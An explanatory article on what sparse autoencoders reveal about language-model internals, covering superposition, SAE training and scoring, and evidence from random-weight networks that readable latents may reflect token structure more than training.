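# What the success of unsupervised feature discovery does and does not prove about neural networks

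## What dictionary learning does and what people infer from it

Dictionary learning is a family of methods that represent each item in a data set as a weighted sum of a few elements from a larger learned set, the dictionary. Since 2023 researchers have applied it widely to the internal states of neural networks, especially language models, hoping to find the concepts a network uses. This research belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. The method is unsupervised, meaning that nobody specifies in advance which concepts it should find. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the SAE to decades of earlier work on sparse coding and reports that it reached models with billions of parameters in mid-2024.

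An SAE yields thousands or millions of directions, and people can name many of them. People draw several different claims about the network from this success, and it does not support them all equally well.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer produces a vector of numbers called an activation. In some layers, a nonlinear function acts on each entry of the vector separately, and researchers call those entries neurons.

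The obvious way to interpret a layer, looking for what makes each neuron fire, often fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in the vision network Inception v1 responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

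One explanation is superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions. A feature here is a unit that the network itself is supposed to represent. Features stored this way interfere with each other. When one is active, the reading along a neighbouring direction is slightly different from zero, even if that direction's own feature is inactive. If features are sparse, so that few are active at once, interference is rare, and a nonlinear function can filter out small errors.

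Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a tiny network that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the trained network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition does arise, then, in small networks trained on suitable data, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what carries over to real networks. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

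Behind this picture stands the linear representation hypothesis, the view that an activation x is a sparse weighted sum of feature directions:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ = Σⱼ aⱼfⱼ, with only a few aⱼ different from zero.

Each fⱼ is a fixed direction, each aⱼ is the strength of that feature on the current token, and the number of features m can be much larger than the number of dimensions n. Elhage and colleagues split the idea into two properties: activations decompose into parts that can be understood independently, and each part corresponds to a direction. Only the step from features to activation has to be linear, so a feature may be an arbitrarily complicated function of the text. One argument for the hypothesis is that a typical layer begins with a linear map, so its neurons can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step.

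What counts as a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They used the third, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. The second definition guarantees that people can understand every feature, while the third allows features that no person would recognise.

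### The sparse autoencoder

Someone who sees only the activations has to recover both the directions and their strengths. When there are more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations can produce the same x, and only the sparsity requirement narrows them down. Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. An SAE approximates the solution with little computation, and Bricken and colleagues chose it partly because it scales to billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might extract information from the activations that the network's own simple layers could not access.

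An SAE has two parts:

Encoder: z = ReLU(Wx + b)

Decoder: x̂ = c + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

The encoder multiplies the activation by a weight matrix W, adds a bias b, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry zⱼ of the result is a latent. The decoder adds up the latents' directions dⱼ, weighted by the latents' values, plus a constant c. The directions together form the dictionary. It is overcomplete, with more directions than the activation has dimensions; Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give 16, 32 and 64 times as many as examples. Training adjusts all these parameters to reduce the loss

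L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|.

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, penalises the total size of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) fixes the length of every direction at one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions to match, without making the latents any sparser. The loss does not measure meaning or what later layers do with the activation.

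For example, suppose a dictionary has three directions in two dimensions, at 120 degrees to one another: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose also that these are the true feature directions, and that only the second feature is active, with strength 2, so x = 2d₂ = (−1, 1.73). The rows of W equal the three directions, and the biases and the constant are zero. The dot products of x with the directions are −1, 2 and −1. ReLU sets the two negative values, which are pure interference, to zero, leaving z = (0, 2, 0). The decoder then returns 2d₂, the original activation.

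The L1 penalty pushes training towards latent values that are slightly too small, an effect researchers call shrinkage. With λ = 0.2, the exact answer has a loss of 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.40. If the encoder's biases drop to −0.1, the active latent falls to 1.9, the squared error rises to 0.01, and the penalty falls to 0.38, so the total loss is only 0.39.

If the first and second features are active together, each with strength 1, then x = (0.5, 0.87). The encoder with zero biases returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), half the true strengths, because each of the two directions points partly away from the other. A dictionary that included (0.5, 0.87) as a direction could reproduce this activation with one latent at 1, for a penalty of λ instead of 2λ. So if two features often occur together, a merged direction that corresponds to neither can give a lower loss.

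Most variants of the SAE change how it enforces sparsity:

- The ReLU version is the one written out above, with the L1 penalty.
- TopK keeps the k largest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero, which, according to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), removes both the need for the L1 penalty and the shrinkage it causes.
- BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), applies the same budget to a whole batch of activations, so that complex inputs can have more active latents than simple ones.
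- JumpReLU, the subject of *Jumping Ahead* (2024), gives each latent a learned positive threshold below which its value is zero, and penalises the number of active latents instead of their total size.
- Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to reconstruct the activation alone, an arrangement that, as *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) suggests, rewards placing the most meaningful latents first.

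### How researchers score an SAE

Sparsity has a simple measure, L0, the average number of latents active on one input. For accuracy the standard measure is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²,

where E stands for the average over the data. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no improvement on always returning the mean activation. Suppose the data in the example above consist of 2d₁, 2d₂ and 2d₃ in equal shares. Their mean is zero and their average squared distance from it is 4, so the shrunken reconstruction, with its squared error of 0.01, has an explained variance of 1 − 0.01/4 = 0.9975 at an L0 of 1. The two numbers belong together, because an SAE with more active latents can usually reconstruct more. A companion measure, loss recovered, tracks how well the network still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

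Neither number measures readability, so researchers use an auto-interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can predict where a latent fires from a written description of it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used procedure. It first records where each latent fires across ten million tokens of text. A language model, the explainer, then receives 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens marked and the latent's activation strength on each listed, and writes a short description. A scorer model then makes predictions from that description.

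In the detection test, the scorer sees five passages in shuffled order and answers 1 or 0 for each, according to whether the latent should fire anywhere in it. Given a description about positions in American football, it should accept a passage about a tight end and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In the fuzzing test, each passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether all the marked tokens fit the description. For the same description, it should accept marks on "tight end" but reject marks on "about" and "men", even in a sentence about football coaches.

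Paulo and colleagues scored each latent on 100 passages that activate it, ten from each tenth of its range of strengths, and 100 that do not. Guessing would give 0.5, and random descriptions had a median of 0.51 on both tests. A latent's scores can differ between the tests. One latent, which the explainer described as marking verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because the description identified the right tokens but was too vague about the contexts. Older studies, including that of Cunningham and colleagues, used a simulation test, in which a model predicts the latent's strength on each token and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. Simulation scores are not comparable with fuzzing or detection scores.

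A high score can also be easy to get. Paulo and colleagues point out that randomly chosen contrast passages seldom contain the token a latent fires on. The test therefore cannot distinguish a latent that fires on a token wherever it occurs from one that fires on it only in a particular context, although the second would be much better evidence of computation.

### Five claims

Saying that an SAE "finds the features of the network" makes several claims at once, and they require different evidence. A hypothetical latent that fires on French text illustrates this.

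The structure claim is that the activations are sparse sums of directions that people can interpret. Low L0, high explained variance and high auto-interpretability scores would support it, as would a French latent that fired on French and little else. This evidence wouldn't show where the structure came from. Because French has its own vocabulary, an SAE might find a French latent even in an untrained network, as long as the network keeps different tokens apart.

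The training claim is that training produced the structure, and that the data or the architecture alone did not. But an SAE learns from activations, so, as Bricken and colleagues noted, its latents "could in theory represent structure in the training data alone". If the same procedure produced no French latent and far lower scores on a network of the same architecture with random weights, that would favour the training claim. It would not show whether an SAE started from different random values might fit the activations equally well while splitting French into formal and informal registers or merging it with Spanish.

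The uniqueness claim is that the dictionary found is the right one, not one of many equally good ones. SAEs of different sizes and starting values would support this claim if they found the same directions, especially alongside a proof that the data meet the conditions for a unique dictionary. But even a direction that every SAE finds may be idle, meaning that it is present in the activations but no later layer uses it. Interpretability researchers met this problem earlier with probing classifiers, small models trained to predict properties such as sentence length from activations. Barez and colleagues credit that work, which flourished between 2016 and 2019, with producing a rich catalogue of the information present in activations, but urge care in drawing conclusions from its presence.

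The use claim is that the network computes with the units found, and the natural way to test it is to intervene on them. If subtracting the French latent's contribution made the network worse at predicting French words without changing its other predictions, that would be a good sign that later layers use the direction. It wouldn't be evidence about the rest of the layer, where much of the computation might depend on something the SAE missed.

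The completeness claim is that the units found account for all, or nearly all, of the information the layer carries. One could support it by replacing every activation with its reconstruction and showing that the network's predictions hardly change on varied text.

The claims are not ordered so that each presupposes the one before. For example, two quite different dictionaries could both reconstruct a layer almost perfectly, which would support completeness but count against uniqueness. Bricken and colleagues set three requirements for a useful decomposition, which correspond roughly to structure, use and completeness: people can interpret when each latent is active, people can interpret its downstream effects, and the latents explain a significant part of what the layer does. They took no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are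 a convenient description after the fact.

### Null models and the saliency-map precedent

An auto-interpretability score of 0.8 means little unless we know what score the same procedure gives when the supposed cause is absent. Researchers can find out by running the same analysis on a null model, a system that lacks that cause by construction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a famous accidental example. In 2009, researchers placed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions shown. They had used a standard analysis that did not correct for the number of statistical tests.

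Saliency maps are an interpretability tool that colours each pixel of an image by its importance to a classifier's answer. Researchers tended to judge saliency methods by how sensible the maps looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests that do not depend on looks. In the first, they replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new classifier until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This classifier has learned nothing general about what the images show, so its maps should differ from the original classifier's if they explain learned relationships.

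The maps did change for the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would alter the output, and for GradCAM, so both methods passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. Results were mixed for integrated gradients and for the product of gradient and input. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had been randomized, but the signs of the values no longer matched the original. The outline came from the input image, which these methods in effect multiply by something else. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a classical image filter that involves no classifier, and got pictures very similar to some of the saliency maps.

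A null model can also mislead. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result depends on the task. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so good maps of a trained network and a random one may both highlight it, and their similarity is then not evidence against the method. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks where the two maps should differ, such as paired photographs of an espresso and a baboon where only the espresso determines the label. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation did distinguish trained from random networks. Yona and Greenfeld still held that an explanation should depend on the model, but warned that passing the test may be too weak a requirement to separate good methods from bad.

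The same logic applies to SAEs. When a random-weight network matches a trained one on some score, that score doesn't support the training claim, though the trained network may have learned something the score doesn't measure. Other nulls suit other questions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists networks with a single block reset to random values, randomly rotated activations, shuffled labels and partly trained checkpoints. Such tests can take little compute. Twenty random draws are enough for a result below the conventional 5% threshold, because the smallest p-value that B draws allow is 1/(B + 1). No comparison of this kind settles the uniqueness claim by itself, because if several incompatible dictionaries fit the trained network equally well, all of them may score better than the random baseline.

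## What studies of trained models found

Two studies from 2023 established that SAEs find readable directions in language models. Both used networks that are tiny by current standards, but later work has kept much of their method.

### Latents against neurons

Bricken and colleagues studied a single-layer version of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, which processes each token separately and contains the neurons. The model had 512 neurons and was trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text dataset. They recorded 8 billion activations of the neurons and trained SAEs on them, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They mostly analyzed a dictionary of 4,096 latents, eight times the number of neurons.

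One latent in that dictionary fires on Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. That share rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where it is strongly active. The latent misses some Arabic text, such as some instances of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic latent fires instead. No single neuron plays the same role. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part.

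Bricken and colleagues found similar latents for Hebrew, for DNA sequences and for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. The smallest dictionary had one base64 latent, and the dictionary of 4,096 had three. One of the three fired on letters and another on digits. The third made no sense until they noticed that it fired on strings that decode into ordinary text. This latent shows why an unsupervised method is attractive, because a researcher who had to specify concepts in advance would probably not have included it.

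These examples were easy to check because simple rules identify Arabic or DNA, but they may not be typical. To judge the typical latent, one author rated a random sample of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He scored 412 ranges of activation strength from 162 units. Including weak activations matters because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when the rater sees only their strongest examples. He gave each range up to 14 points, based on his confidence in an interpretation, its specificity, its fit with the text and its fit with the tokens that the unit makes more likely. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 means that he could not even form a hypothesis.

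Ratings from one member of the research team are weak evidence, but an automated test on many more units gave the same result. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote a description of each unit from 49 examples and used it to predict how strongly the unit would activate in 60 new passages. The predictions were clearly better for latents than for neurons. Both comparisons leave out 460 of the 4,096 latents, about 11%, which never fired or fired on fewer than one token in a million. Bricken and colleagues could interpret almost none of the latents that fired this rarely, and they think SAE training produces them.

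Researchers trained two networks that differed only in their random starting values, then learned a separate dictionary of latents for each. For the median latent in the first dictionary, the best match in the second had a correlation of 0.72 across the same text. For neurons, the figure was 0.46. The latents are therefore not an accident of one training run, but the match could come from the training text, which was the same for both networks.

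### Latents against other directions

Neurons are a weak opponent if superposition is real, because the theory predicts that they will be hard to read. Cunningham and colleagues compared SAEs with several other ways of choosing directions. They worked with Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models, and mainly with the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Their baselines were:

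- the coordinates of the residual stream itself, the nearest thing it has to neurons;
- random directions;
- principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most;
- independent component analysis (ICA), which finds directions along which the values look least like a normal distribution.

For 150 directions of each type, GPT-4 wrote a description from five passages that activated the direction strongly. GPT-3.5 then used the description to simulate the activations on ten other passages, half strongly activating and half random. In the early layers, the SAE latents scored much higher on average than all the baselines, but the lead shrank with depth. By layer 4 ICA did about as well, and in the final layer the SAE had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well there, or that latents in later layers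 are harder to describe because they have more to do with the next token than with the current one.

Individual scores varied widely even where the average was good. Among the first five latents of the layer 1 dictionary, one for the number 5 scored 0.57 and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

The strength of ICA fits the superposition picture. Along an arbitrary direction, an activation is the sum of small contributions from many features, so its value is roughly normally distributed. Along the direction of a sparse feature, the value is usually near zero and occasionally large, and ICA looks for directions with this pattern. Cunningham and colleagues found that heavier-tailed directions had higher scores, although the correlation was only about 0.2.

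The test included strongly activating passages, which are easy to tell from random ones, and this might have inflated the scores. With only random passages, all the scores fell, but the SAE latents stayed ahead, again mostly in the early layers. Dictionaries with fewer latents than the activation has dimensions scored about as well as overcomplete ones. Overcomplete dictionaries reconstructed more of the activation, but they weren't needed for high auto-interpretability scores, so high scores alone are not evidence of superposition.

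The random directions are the most informative baseline. A language model can write a plausible description of almost anything, and if that were enough for a good score, every set of directions would score well. Random directions went through the same procedure as the SAE's directions and scored much lower, which rules out the idea that any basis would score equally well, at least in the layers where the SAE has a clear lead.

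The SAE outperformed the other methods, but the readable structure it found may still come from the text. All the methods received activations from the same trained network on the same passages. Suppose the text contains sparse patterns, such as stretches of Arabic or DNA, and the network merely carries them over into its activations. A method that searches for sparse directions will find these patterns, and a random direction will usually miss them. The SAE would therefore do better whether the network had learned the patterns or passed them on.

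### Scaling to large models

In 2023, it was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the network. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The share of dead latents, which never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, was 2% in the smallest dictionary and 65% in the largest, leaving the largest with about 12 million working latents.

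Descriptions of 100 random latents again predicted their activations significantly better than descriptions of 100 random neurons did. Most latents also did not closely match any single neuron, since 82% of a random sample from the smallest dictionary had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer.

The new finding was that some latents were abstract. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge fired on the first sentence of its Wikipedia article in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages. It also fired on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Another latent fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme code and on a division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. A third fired on the name of a function that performed addition, even when the function did so by calling another function.

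The text alone does not easily explain latents like these. The Chinese and Greek sentences share almost no tokens, and there is no obvious reason why an untrained network would represent them alike. This is the best hint in the early work that SAEs pick up something a network has learned, but it is only a hint. Templeton and colleagues chose latents with straightforward interpretations for close study, and when they rated random latents, they compared them only with neurons. The ratings don't show how many latents are as abstract as the one for the bridge. Templeton and colleagues also acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to test whether the latents faithfully capture the model's computation.

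In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, also from 2024, researchers at OpenAI trained a TopK dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations, using 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of the latents were dead. The researchers initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trained dead latents to reproduce what the reconstruction had missed. These two changes accounted for most of the reduction in dead latents. Reconstruction error fell predictably as dictionaries grew, and larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

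The OpenAI researchers looked for more than low error at a low L0, because a dictionary of unlimited size could give every possible activation its own direction. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent at a time and reveal no structure. Their tests included whether simple text patterns could predict when a latent fires. They considered an auto-interpretability score insufficient, because the broad description "fires on the word stop" can score well for a unit that fires only at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Larger dictionaries generally did better on their quality measures, but a large fraction of the randomly chosen activations they examined, especially in GPT-4, did not fit a single clear meaning.

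### Dictionaries and scores in 2026

Training SAEs has become routine since the work on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for every layer of seven open models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. The dictionaries have about 32,000 to 128,000 latents, far fewer than the largest dictionaries of 2024, and 50 or 100 latents are active on each token. Nearly all the dictionaries have a negligible number of dead latents. The Qwen Team uses the SAEs in model development, for instance to detect toxic text and to stop a model from switching to Chinese in the middle of an English answer.

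He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained another set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on three Qwen3 models, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 of 80 or 160. They report substantial explained variance in almost every layer of the smallest model. They argue that, because SAEs now work on several model families, the method's success reflects general properties of how language models organise their representations. The breadth of the evidence makes it unlikely that the result is specific to one family. But all these models learned from human text, and researchers run human text through them to collect activations, so the text could again be the common cause.

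An SAE can explain nearly all the variance in a model's activations and still miss much of the variation outside a single direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs with 64 active latents on ten models and obtained an explained variance of 99.6% on GPT-2 and 99.96% on Qwen-2.5-7B. In many language models, a few entries of the activation are extremely large on certain tokens. As a result, most of the variance lies along one direction, which an SAE can reproduce almost exactly. In Qwen-2.5-7B, that direction accounts for about 99.89% of the variance. The SAE fails to explain 33% of the remaining 0.11%, but this adds only about 0.04% to the total error.

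The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, depending on the model. They still did better than 64 principal components. So the activations have a sparse description that beats a standard alternative, though the headline scores overstate its accuracy. The distortion is smaller in some published dictionaries. In Gemma Scope 2, a collection for Google's Gemma models, leaving out the dominant direction roughly doubles the unexplained share.

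### The model or the data?

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and grades the types of evidence behind them. For the description of a latent, it counts a label drawn from selected examples as weak evidence and correct predictions on unseen text as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence requires counterexamples and near misses. Most of the ratings above are moderate evidence by this standard. They support the structure claim well, with reservations about late layers and the many activations that fit no clear meaning.

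Bricken and colleagues asked whether the latents describe the model or the data. An activation depends on both the text and what the network does to it, and an SAE learns from the two combined. Correlations in the text can persist through the first part of the network, so readable latents might be "artifacts of dataset correlations projected into a different space". Like the hypothetical French latent, the Arabic latent could be such an artifact, because Arabic script has its own tokens.

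Ratings of where a latent fires cannot settle this, because both explanations predict the same firing. For the same reason, the ratings do not test the training claim or the use claim. They also do not test whether the dictionary is unique or complete. To look for an answer, Bricken and colleagues examined how the latents affect the network's output, and they also examined a copy of the network whose weights they had shuffled.

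## Dictionary learning on networks with random weights

If readable latents come from the text and not from training, an SAE should find similar latents in an untrained network with random weights. Researchers can test this by using such a network as the null model and comparing its latents with those from the trained network.

### The shuffled one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues tried this on their one-layer model in 2023 by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix. Each matrix kept the same values, so any difference between the latents from the trained and shuffled models had to come from how training had arranged the weights.

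Many latents from the shuffled network fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of a recognizable kind of text, such as program code or LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. Bricken and colleagues found no interpretation that made much sense for any latent outside the single-token group. They concluded that training "creates a richer structure" in the activations than the token distribution alone does.

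They reached this conclusion by looking through the latents, without the blind ratings and automated scores they had used to compare latents with neurons. The control also gave some support to the opposite view, since a random-weight network had readable latents too, though dull ones. With enough of them, such a network might score well on the measures researchers use to judge dictionaries.

### Five versions of Pythia

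Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, measured how well. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

- the trained model;
- a model with all its weights redrawn from a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance as each trained matrix;
- the same, except that it keeps the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for each token at the input) and the matching output weights;
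- "step 0", the model's actual starting weights before any training;
- a noise control, which keeps the trained weights but replaces the embedding of every token with fresh random numbers each time the token occurs.

The three random-weight versions serve as controls for one another. Training changes the sizes of weights as well as their arrangement, so a difference between the trained model and step 0 could reflect size alone. Redrawing the weights at their trained scale removes most of that difference. All three versions randomize the network but train the whole SAE. Korznikov and colleagues later did the reverse, training SAEs with partly frozen dictionaries on trained networks.

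Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of each version, using 100 million tokens of RedPajama, a public text dataset. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 latents active at a time. They trained SAEs on every layer of the smallest models, every second layer of the 1-billion-parameter model and every fourth layer of the largest.

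They then drew 100 random latents from each SAE for the fuzzing test, in which a scorer judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the latent's description. Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, wrote the descriptions and did the scoring. The test is measured by AUROC, the area under a curve that plots correct acceptances against false ones. It equals the probability that the scorer ranks a random correct passage above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

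### Similar scores

The trained and random-weight networks had similar scores at every model size, and all scored far above the noise control. Scores rose with model size in every version but the control. They fell with depth in the models of 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, but not noticeably in the 1-billion-parameter model. In the largest model, only the trained version got worse in the later layers. The detection test showed the same patterns.

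The noise control kept all the trained weights, but its input vectors carried no information about which token they represented, and its latents scored at chance. A network with random weights and stable token vectors scored well, even when those vectors were random. In this experiment, a good score therefore depended on whether each token had a consistent input vector, and hardly at all on whether the network had been trained.

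Reconstruction, measured by explained variance, was also broadly similar for the trained and random-weight networks, and often far lower for the noise control. Heap and colleagues suggest that normally distributed noise has the least structure for an SAE to exploit, because the normal distribution has the highest entropy for a given mean and variance. On several measures, the redrawn networks were closer to the trained model than step 0 was, especially in the total size of the latents in larger models, which fits the suspicion that the scale of the weights matters.

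Loss recovered can't settle the matter, because it has no useful meaning for a random-weight network. The usual formula is

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀),

where H is the network's ordinary prediction loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction in place of the activation, and H₀ is its loss with the activation set to zero. A random-weight network predicts text very badly in all three cases, so the ratio compares differences that say nothing about language.

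Heap and colleagues varied the set-up to see whether the similarity depended on it. The similarity held for dictionaries 16 to 128 times the width of the activation in the 160-million-parameter model, and with 16 active latents as well as 32. Training on a billion tokens instead of 100 million made no qualitative difference in the two models they checked.

SAEs trained on Pythia-1B with only twice as many latents as dimensions, and only four latents active at a time, reconstructed the activations clearly worse, yet their auto-interpretability scores stayed similar. A high average score therefore doesn't even show that a dictionary describes the activations well. The score does reflect some failures, though. For SAEs trained on just one million tokens, it dropped steeply in the later layers.

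### How many tokens a latent fires on

Similar scores do not imply similar latents. Heap and colleagues suspected that random-weight networks gave simple latents tied to particular tokens, while the trained network also gave abstract ones. To check this on a large scale, they took the passages that activated each latent most strongly and calculated the entropy of its activation over tokens:

entropy = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ,

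where pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t. A latent that fires only on "vegetables" has an entropy of zero, and the value grows as the activation spreads over more tokens.

Entropy rose with depth in the trained model but stayed low at every depth in the random-weight networks. The noise control had high entropy throughout, as expected when tokens have no stable identity.

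Heap and colleagues published the entropy and fuzzing score of two randomly chosen latents at each of eight layers in each version of Pythia-6.9B. Each cell below is an average over eight latents.

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Fuzzing AUROC, layers 0–12 | Fuzzing AUROC, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Redrawn, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
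| Redrawn, embeddings included | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Over all 16 latents, the trained model averages 0.85, the three random-weight versions 0.84 to 0.87, and the noise control 0.49. With so few latents, differences of a few hundredths are not meaningful. The difference in entropy is much too large to be due to chance. In layers 16 to 28, all eight trained latents have an entropy above 0.41, and none of the 24 latents from random-weight networks exceeds 0.16.

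Individual latents show the same contrast. In a network with redrawn weights, a latent in layer 16 fires on the word "record", with an entropy of 0.001 and a score of 0.969. Another, in layer 28, fires on the ampersand and has a perfect score. In layer 20 of the trained model, a latent fires on pieces of celebrities' surnames, including Dunham and Jolie, so no single token explains when it fires. Its entropy is 0.639 and its score is 0.900.

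### The single-token reply

Some interpretability researchers replied that the similar scores were unsurprising and were only weak evidence against SAEs. Single-token latents are the easiest to describe, because a description such as "fires on the word *record*" lets a scorer predict almost every case correctly. If most of a random-weight network's latents are of this kind, they will raise its average score even if the rest score poorly.

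Some made-up numbers show how this could work. Suppose single-token latents score 0.95 in any network. In a random-weight network, four fifths of the latents are single-token and the rest, which are broader, score 0.65, so the average is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.89. In a trained network, only half the latents are single-token and the broader half score 0.80, so the average is 0.875. The random-weight network has a slightly higher average even though its broader latents score much lower.

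The Pythia data fit this account. Among the 48 latents sampled from the three random-weight versions, the 25 with an entropy below 0.1 have an average score of 0.90, and the other 23 average 0.81. Only three have an entropy above 0.2, and they score 0.80, 0.66 and 0.62. The trained model has ten latents above 0.2, with an average score of 0.80. Latents of comparable entropy in the noise control score about 0.49, so high entropy alone does not produce a good score.

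Heap and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted entropy against score for all the scored latents in several layers. In each random-weight version, latents that fired on more tokens tended to have worse scores. The relationship was weaker in the trained model, where some latents had both high entropy and high scores. They took this to suggest that average scores hide a real difference, and that only training on language produces the more complex latents.

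The reply is right about the averages, but it defends only the trained network, not the score. If easy latents can raise a random-weight network's score to 0.87, then the same score for a trained network is not evidence that it has learned anything. A high score for an individual latent is not evidence of learning either. In the first layer of the trained Pythia-6.9B, one latent fires on the name fragment "Kre" and has a score of 0.961. It is readable, but a random-weight network has latents just like it.

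Some published descriptions also suggest that a latent can score highly without having a single meaning, or even a correct description. For one latent from a fully redrawn network, the explainer listed core, literature, meals and fog, which have nothing in common, and the description scored 0.915. Another latent fires on the letters "cou" in "couple" and in the French "découvrir", but the explainer's description, "Polite expressions of gratitude", scored 0.946. A step-0 latent that fires on "Sant" in "Santorini" and "Santini" had a description about past-tense verbs that scored 0.923. These latents may also fire on other tokens outside the five passages printed for each. Paulo and colleagues found that random descriptions usually score about 0.5, so such cases should be exceptions, but several appear in a sample of 48.

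### What entropy misses

Entropy is a rough proxy for abstractness and can overstate or understate it. The noise control has the highest entropy in the early layers, even though its latents are meaningless. High entropy is informative only when the latent also has a description that predicts where it fires.

An entropy comparison would tend to understate what training adds, because a latent with low entropy can still reflect something the network has learned. A latent that fires on "the" only in mathematical prose has the same zero entropy as one that fires on every "the", although the network must take the surrounding text into account to produce the first. Bricken and colleagues found many such context-dependent latents in their trained one-layer model. One of their larger dictionaries had more than a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", each in different contexts.

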